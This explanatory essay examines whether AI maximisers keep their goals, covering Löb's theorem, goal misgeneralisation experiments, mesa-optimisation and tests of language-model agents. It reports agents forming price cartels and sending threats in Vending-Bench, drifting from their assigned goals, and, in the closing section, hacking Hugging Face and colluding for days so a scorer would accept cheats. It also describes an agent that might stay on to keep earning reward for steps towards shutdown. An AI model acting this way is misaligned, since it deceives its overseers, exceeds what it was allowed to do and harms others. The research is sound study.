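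Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose badly in an ordinary decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money, and takes the $10 only if it finds none.

Suppose the agent proved the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5 and gets half the money it could have had, even though it still has the right goal and has made no error in logic.

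### Partial solutions

The maximiser could avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Probabilistic reasoning offers a more promising approach. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A system might therefore be highly confident in its successor without proving that all the successor's conclusions are true. Armstrong did not show that such a system would leave its own design unchanged.

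Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that some agents of this kind would. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations together. If changing its responses later would achieve something, choosing those responses in the first place would achieve it too, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

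The proof assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves. Häggström's captor will build a heap of paperclips only if the maximiser adopts a new goal, which breaks this assumption by rewarding the change of goal itself. Alice may be less of a problem, because an updateless agent should keep a promise it would have wanted to commit to, so it might not need to change its goal to win her trust.

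This agent never has to trust its later self, because it has already made all the decisions. A more realistic version chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice. It forgets its first choice before making the second, though it always knows whether it is making the first or the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself as one that chooses all its responses together.

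If there are no traps like this, Demski and colleagues can show that the more realistic agent doesn't prefer to rewrite itself either, but only under strong assumptions. Each rewrite can change only one response and cannot cause further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even then, the agent might rewrite itself when it expects the change to make no difference.

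*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note with no named author, claims to relax the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choices. The agent may misjudge them at first, provided that its average error shrinks towards zero as it learns. If the proof holds up, this would be more realistic, but an average can shrink towards zero even if the errors never stop. For example, the agent could make an equally bad error at its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on forever. A shrinking average would therefore not be enough if a single error could destroy the agent's terminal goal.

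### A thousand small risks

A maximiser that acts without proof has to accept some risk to its goal whenever it changes itself. If each change keeps the goal intact with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* changes keep it intact with probability *pⁿ*. A probability of 0.999 may sound safe, but over a thousand changes it gives

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

After 5,000 changes, the probability that the system still has its goal is below 1%. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through 1,000 changes, the system would have to reduce the risk from each change to about 1 in 100,000.

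The risks would no longer be independent if the system checked itself against a stored copy of its original goal. Suppose the copy stays undamaged and the system restores its goal from it after every hundred changes. Just before the tenth restoration, only the last hundred changes can have damaged the goal, so it is intact with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. This assumes that the restorations always happen, but a system whose goal has changed has no reason to restore the old one and may have a good reason to delete the copy.

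Comparing each new version with the original before switching to it would be safer, because the system still has the goal that the check protects. If the check catches 99% of harmful changes, the risk from each change falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The system must also protect the check from its own rewrites and remain able to interpret its copy of the original goal. For example, the diamond maximiser could keep an exact copy of its original definition but be unable to identify what counts as carbon.

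Testing every change with the same method would also link their risks. If the system is 99.9% confident that its method never passes a harmful change, it can be at least 99.9% confident that all thousand changes are safe. But a flawed method might miss the same kind of damage many times. A general proof that a method is safe would therefore be very valuable, even if it took far more work than testing one change. Experience alone cannot replace such a proof for permanent changes because, as Demski and colleagues point out, the agent never observes all their consequences.

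The calculation also treats the goal as either intact or lost, but some damage might hardly matter, such as losing the part that counts zinc clips when zinc is scarce.

A maximiser might even accept a high risk of losing its goal. Suppose each change lets it make 1% more clips but has a 0.1% chance of destroying the goal, after which it makes none. Each change multiplies the expected number of future clips by 1.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.009, so it is worth making. A thousand such changes multiply the expected number by about 7,700, even though the system will probably have lost its goal by the end. This loss would be a diversion only if the system knew of a check that would have saved more clips than running it would lose, and did not run it.

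## Can learning turn a means into an end?

So far, the maximiser has started with a terminal goal that it might lose. But developers train most capable AI systems, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward rather than giving the system a goal directly. If getting wire always came just before the reward for making clips, a system might learn to get wire without learning that the wire was for making clips.

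### How wire acquires value

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton named in 1988, is a common way to learn which states lead to reward. The learner keeps an estimate V(*s*) of the reward it can expect from each state *s* onwards. Whenever it moves to a new state *s′*, it corrects its estimate for the state it has just left. Without discounting, the rule is

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α × [*r* + V(*s′*) − V(*s*)],

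where *r* is the reward for the step and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the learner expected and what now seems likely.

Suppose a learner goes from a dealer to a store full of wire, makes a batch of clips, and gets a reward of 1. All its estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. After three rounds the clip machines break, so the wire no longer leads to reward.

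| Round | Reward | Value of being at the dealer | Value of having wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Value spreads back from the clips to the wire, and then to the dealer. When the machines break, it disappears in the same order. The dealer's value even rises in the fourth round, because the learner updates it when it reaches the store, before it finds out that the machines have stopped.

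These values are forecasts, much like the stored values that Yudkowsky calls cached intermediate states. Wire remains only a means as long as the learner keeps correcting these forecasts, but the corrections stop if training stops. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after a training cut-off an agent chooses actions but no longer learns, whereas people do both at the same time. If training had ended after the third round, the system would go on valuing wire at 0.88 however long the machines stayed broken. A system that planned with a model of the factory could avoid this by recalculating the value of wire as soon as it received information about the breakdown.

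The learner can also keep valuing wire because it never encounters wire without clips. Its forecasts are then accurate, so it has no errors to correct, and its experience is equally consistent with the goal being wire or clips.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case like this in a computer game. The agent ran through each level from left to right, avoiding enemies, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

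The agent had two parts, a "critic" that estimated values and an "actor" that chose actions. The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values to the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end, which showed that the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

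### Keys and chests

Reaching the end of a level is a weak example of a subgoal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues used a maze with keys and chests, an idea they took from Matthew Barnett. The agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up one key. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with three keys and six chests, for example, every key is useful, because the agent runs out of keys before it runs out of chests. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward.

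In the test levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of the episode on this while there were still chests to open.

The researchers describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent encountered keys more often than it earned rewards. But they accept that other descriptions might fit their agents' behaviour. A simple habit of heading for anything that looks like a key would explain much of it, including the attempts to reach the corner of the screen.

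The agent seems to have learned the means in place of the end. This is also not quite goal displacement, because we have no evidence that the agent ever had the goal of opening chests. The result is just as bad for someone who wanted an agent that opens chests, but a maximiser that already had the right goal would not necessarily make the same mistake.

### How many exceptions does training need?

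The obvious remedy is to include some training levels where extra keys are useless. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how many such levels are needed. Their ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their exceptional levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were exceptional. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze where cheese was usually in the corner, but only about 1% in one where it was usually on a dish. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the agent's pursuit of the wrong goal.

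A few exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal, because training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are exceptional. An agent that plays perfectly in ordinary levels and scores 0 in the exceptional ones has an average at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal.

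Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing levels by regret, the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret in the exceptional levels, so training uses those levels more often. They proved that an agent trained to keep its worst regret close to the minimum would score close to the best possible after any change in the mix of levels.

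The best possible score was hard to know. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most advanced method worked in all three mazes even if only one level in 100,000 was exceptional. But the same method did worse than standard training in the maze with keys when they estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with so few chests, so the estimates were unreliable.

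A designer could train a paperclip maximiser in the same way on closed factories, broken machines and brittle wire. This would work only for exceptions that the training could include and reward correctly.

### Values left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system in stages, and what it learned to value in one stage may persist after the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of these agents to find a different object. In all, they trained 108 agents and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

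The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value features of the first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object lacked them.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training changes those values only until the goal object is worth enough. Suppose it has to be worth 10, and the agent learns colours and shapes equally easily and never confuses them. Training on a red cross makes red and the cross shape worth 5 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, it is already worth 5 because it is red, so training adds 2.5 each to red and the diamond shape. The agent will now tend to prefer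 a blue cross, worth 5, to a blue diamond, worth 2.5, although its latest training rewarded only diamonds.

Similarly, developers might first reward a system for getting wire and later for making clips. Wire would still lead to clips in the second stage, so nothing would reduce the value it had acquired in the first. But getting one object in these mazes did not help an agent get another, and the agents were small networks that the researchers trained once each. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

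It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, which also go through several stages of training. Brown and Young cite experiments in which further training on a narrow task made such models misbehave much more widely, but they say researchers still cannot predict these effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin game to illustrate how a system can learn the wrong goal. It also describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The report treats that as a fault in the goal the systems were given.

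### When the reward already contains the means

A system that learns its reward from people's choices can mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true may learn to value vegetables for their own sake on her behalf.

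They show that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake under certain conditions. The method assumes that people choose between short sequences of events by the reward each contains, but people also consider what will probably happen next. If the method learns from comparisons between single steps, and these comparisons link all the states, it gives each state a reward equal to its value, apart from a constant. In effect, it copies the worth of a means into the reward, which an ideal maximiser never does.

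Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing reward and value even slightly can be disastrous. In their example, an agent has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can go on to the goal, where it wins a large prize, and then start again.

Say the chance is 1% and the prize is 20. A full round takes 102 steps on average and gains 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives 1 point for the intermediate state. The agent would earn 1 point per step by staying there, but only 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, by completing rounds. So it stays, and under the true reward it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

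Something similar happened in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key. The reward it had learned from human choices was high at the top of the ladder, so it climbed up and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues describe a stranger possibility. If people want a system to shut down and it learns that steps towards shutting down are rewarding, it might stay on to keep taking those steps.

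An agent on the ladder maximises the reward it was trained on, whereas the key collector scored badly on its training reward. Correcting the reward would therefore help the agent on the ladder but not the key collector, whose reward was already correct.

### One learned goal or many?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider whether training could produce a system with a single goal of its own. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for settings of a neural network that earn high reward. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective.

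Training selects a network by its behaviour, so the mesa-objective only has to produce good behaviour during training. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the system is rewarded for the light. A system whose goal is to maximise presses will behave exactly like one whose goal is to maximise light. The delay would let an observer work out that the reward comes from the lamp, but training could still produce either system.

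Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour the means. A system that values a good proxy directly doesn't have to work out why the proxy matters. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. The more complicated the world, the more reasoning a proxy saves. A maximiser needs subgoals for the same reason, so the subgoals that save it the most reasoning may also be the most likely to become ends during training.

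If this account is right, a trained system could meet both demands on a maximiser and still maximise the wrong thing. A system that had learned to value wire might invent excellent subgoals, keep them all subordinate to getting wire, and protect that goal from change. Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

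Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory predicts a less unified system. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same approach to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

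A system trained to make paperclips might have one shard that favours buying wire when it is cheap, another that favours running the machines, and another that favours avoiding fires. These shards might work well together in a normal factory without amounting to the goal of having as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would not be a maximiser, so when its shards conflicted, its behaviour would depend on which one prevailed.

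Turner also argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a system need not learn to pursue reward itself. A system rewarded for eating pizza may come to choose pizza that earns no reward over something else that does. He later limited the argument to methods such as the one used in the coin and key experiments, in which the system learns what to do without a separate model for planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer gwern that a broad range of other methods do produce systems that pursue reward.

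The experiments don't settle which account is better. The actor and critic in the coin game were inconsistent with each other, which counts against the idea that the agent had one goal. Brown and Young's agents ranked objects fairly consistently, as a system with one goal would, but their rankings seem to have come from separate attractions to colours and shapes. These agents may also have been too simple to search through plans.

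A designer could leave less to chance by writing the search procedure by hand and training only a model that predicts the reward. Training would then select for accurate predictions, even if an inaccurate one happened to lead to good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues think this would avoid some of the problems, though the model could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. If the goal were to make paperclips, the designer might also write that goal by hand, so that the system had to learn only how to recognise and make them.

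### Money, the sea and the rulebook

People often come to value what they first wanted only as a means. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people often want to have it more than they want to spend it. He thought money had become part of their happiness, which was still their ultimate end. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this process "intrinsification" and suggests that it could also happen in AI systems, because reinforcement learning resembles the way people learn from pleasure and pain.

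The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives can become independent of the needs they first served, which he called functional autonomy. He described a man who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Temporal-difference learning could easily explain this, since a banker who never goes to sea can't learn that doing so is no longer rewarded. Allport's example of a good workman is harder to explain. The workman keeps doing careful work even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it, so he has had many chances to learn that care is no longer rewarded. Perhaps his pride in the work has become a reward in itself.

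In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves. An office needs its staff to follow the rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes those who do. In time the staff stop thinking about what the rules are for and apply them even when doing so defeats their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew on an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused him American citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of residence in the United States that he needed.

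Valuing a means for its own sake can still serve the original goal. Officials who never question the rules are quick and predictable, and the rules are usually sensible. Singh and colleagues, cited by Langosco and colleagues, found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. Problems arise in unusual cases like Balchen's, or when circumstances change permanently.

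Evolution left people curious even when curiosity doesn't help them have children. This resembles a means becoming an end on a larger scale, but evolution is not an agent and had no goal to lose. GreaterWrong follows the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides in describing people as "adaptation executors", who act on the tendencies evolution gave them without aiming at genetic fitness. *Two notions of a goal* adds that people learn most of their particular aims during their lives, so evolution alone cannot explain why someone comes to love money.

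The human cases show that skill at planning does not prevent a means from becoming an end. A miser may be a brilliant investor, but his skill only makes him better at getting money he will never spend. However, people never had a single terminal goal from which they derived all their other aims, so a miser can come to love money without overcoming a goal that ranks every action by something else. A system that got all its aims from training would be much more like him, however good it became at making paperclips, than a system that recalculated its subgoals from a goal written by hand.

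## How well do current AI agents keep to an assigned goal?

Language models also got whatever aims they have from training, but people who use them as agents give them a further goal in words. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and lets it use tools, such as email or a search engine, to carry out a task. The assigned goal is usually in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads first.

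Nobody knows whether any of these agents is a maximiser. If an agent told to maximise a fund's profits starts buying low-emission stocks instead, it has stopped following its instructions, but profit may never have been its terminal goal. Experiments on such agents can show whether a capable system can devise means to a goal and keep to that goal through a long task, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a terminal goal would last.

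### Tasks that take a person hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times experts on more than a hundred tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time.

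METR's long tasks test whether an agent can find its own subgoals, because METR excludes jobs that split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault, so nobody could list the subgoals beforehand.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best agents' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the strongest agents may now be beyond the range the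 test can measure reliably.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it. METR has also revised its estimates, recalculating the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026.

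The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though often with weaker data. Horizons grew at similar rates there, but METR expects their lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automated tests for success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and running a paperclip business would be very messy. The work would also never be finished, so an agent could not just continue until it passed a test.

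### A vending machine to run

A simulated business comes closer to the maximiser's situation, because there is always more profit to make. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent a vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and instruct a second agent to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

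Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, finished with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. The trouble usually started when a supplier gave a delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. They came later that day, so the agent only had to check again.

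In its worst run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank to one second. By then it had paid $154 in fees over 77 days and was demanding a $272.50 refund for goods that had already arrived.

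Haiku's first mistake was a false belief, not a diversion. But it could have checked its stock again on any of those 77 days, and it kept demanding the refund instead of selling anything. Pursuing that subgoal made it serve its main goal much worse than it could have.

Sonnet also had a milder problem in its most profitable run. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new goods instead of using those in its storeroom, so its stock kept growing. This resembles the maximiser that buys more wire than it can bend. The score didn't reflect much of the waste, because it valued goods in the storeroom at their purchase price.

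Backlund and Petersson's results suggest that the agents did not fail simply because they ran out of memory. An agent could see only its last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), though it could also save notes. But Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, whereas a maximiser would not work less because its costs had fallen.

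### From $500 to $15,500

Agents have become much better at this. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, now runs a version that lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. It counts only the agent's money at the end, so unsold stock no longer raises the score.

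OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 ranks second, with $11,182. The leaderboard gives a spread of $1,074 around Astra's average, which on any usual reading means that none of its five runs ended near zero. Astra therefore doesn't seem to have given up early, as Sonnet once did.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. But an agent can fall far short of this while still pursuing its goal. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for a can of soda, and once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. These are failures of judgement, and they don't suggest that it was pursuing anything other than profit. *AutoVend*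 (2026) argues more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and describes newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

In another version, called the Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

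The agents found these subgoals themselves, and price-fixing served the goal of making money. Heylighen suggests that values learned from human writing filter the plans a language model considers. If these agents had such a filter, it let through profitable plans that most people would disapprove of. But no real customers paid more for water. The agents may have recognised that they were in a simulation, and they might behave differently in a real shop.

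AI agents may have little success running real businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. On its running tally, Santa Picked Up had made 4 sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made 2 sales and lost $503. These results don't show whether an agent lost track of its goal or had a bad idea for a business.

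### Going back to the main goal

A maximiser has to stop pursuing a subgoal once it has served its purpose. Language-model agents sometimes fail to do this. The failure is usually called goal drift, which means that an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund where the agent could either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so the researchers could tell from the agent's purchases which goal it was pursuing.

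In one test, an agent assigned either profit or low emissions as its goal received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget that it invested correctly fell compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. Given a simple statement of the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other completely, removed most of the drift.

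Another test added a subgoal. The agent's main goal was to minimise emissions, but the researchers told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. For example, it might have to grow the fund to $5 billion, check for itself when it had done so, and then sell its high-emission stocks and invest in cleaner ones. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and observed the agent's behaviour over the next ten quarters.

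All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An agent can return to its main goal in its new decisions and still leave much of its money in investments it made for the subgoal.

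Arike and colleagues designed the test to look for early signs of goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. Their follow-up experiments suggest a simpler explanation for the drift, which is that language models tend to continue patterns. By the end of the profit phase, the model's context contains dozens of examples of it buying profitable stocks. When the researchers replaced the whole phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own responses with nonsense, the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do badly again. Most of the correlations between the two tests were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

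### Catching drift from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored an agent 0 if all its money was in the right stocks and 1 if it was all in the wrong ones. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every newer model stayed at almost exactly 0.

The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had been drifting from its goal for 30 quarters. The new model could read its instructions and everything GPT-4o mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before answering did better, though some identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

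The results were similar when GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a subgoal. Most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although their instructions covered the entire budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them within ten quarters.

A model's own history sometimes had the same effect. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This resembles a maximiser protecting its terminal goal from change, but the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the standard version may not have noticed that its instructions had changed. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is preserving a goal or continuing a pattern.

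These experiments have weaknesses as tests of focus. The agent always chooses between two opposite goals, and the right choice is fairly obvious, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have to weigh hundreds of subgoals that all help to some extent. Some departures from the goal may also reflect unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held.

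An agent might also depart from its goal because training gave it other values. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners. In a second setting, Menon and colleagues asked agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, while critically ill patients died in the queue. Most of the newer models kept to this goal, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift more easily than in the fund setting. If an agent did start treating the sickest patients first, its values would probably be part of the reason, not only a failure to keep track of its goal.

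### Consistent and scattered errors

If a future system does something its designers did not intend, it might be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be making a mess in no particular direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

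Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right order of wire is 40 tonnes. An agent that always orders 50 is off by 10 every time, so its squared error is 100, all of it bias. An agent that orders 30 half the time and 50 the other half has the same squared error, but its average order is right, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

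The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Among answers to the same question, those that took longer than usual were also more scattered, though about as accurate on average, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

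Larger models were not always more consistent. On easy questions, the scattered share of their errors fell as they grew. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Small models were also trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their scattered error (variance). They seemed to learn where to go faster than they learned to follow a long path there.

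Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks will probably fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, it would be hard for a trained system to remain a maximiser throughout a long plan. They also give a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that only an extremely small fraction of the ways a system could move from one state to the next optimise one fixed goal.

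This is a smaller problem for a would-be maximiser than it sounds. Training does not pick systems at random, and Grace's pseudo-agents only have to push towards a goal, not optimise it exactly. The measure is also a proportion, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias (consistent error) of 80 and a variance (scattered error) of 20, and a larger model has 10 of each. The scattered share of the error rises from 20% to 50%, even though scattered error halves and consistent error falls to an eighth.

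Scattered errors also don't show that a system lacks a stable goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know the answer, and may guess differently on another day. Most of the tasks had a right answer that the models were presumably trying to give, and the researchers believe the training goals matched the intended ones fairly well. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, the consistent errors it caused would eventually make up most of the mistakes, as capable models made fewer of other kinds.

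### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and found that the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test and then worked together for days to get its scorer to accept cheats (summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

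The agents were assigned to solve the test's problems, and the score was only meant to measure how well they did. If their goal was to solve the problems, cheating to raise the score would be a serious diversion, because it didn't help solve them. If they instead aimed to score well, the hack was a subgoal that served their main goal, as it would be for Omohundro's chess robot when it changes its record of wins instead of playing chess. Training often rewards high scores, so it could have given the agents a goal of this second kind, but their behaviour alone doesn't show which goal they had.

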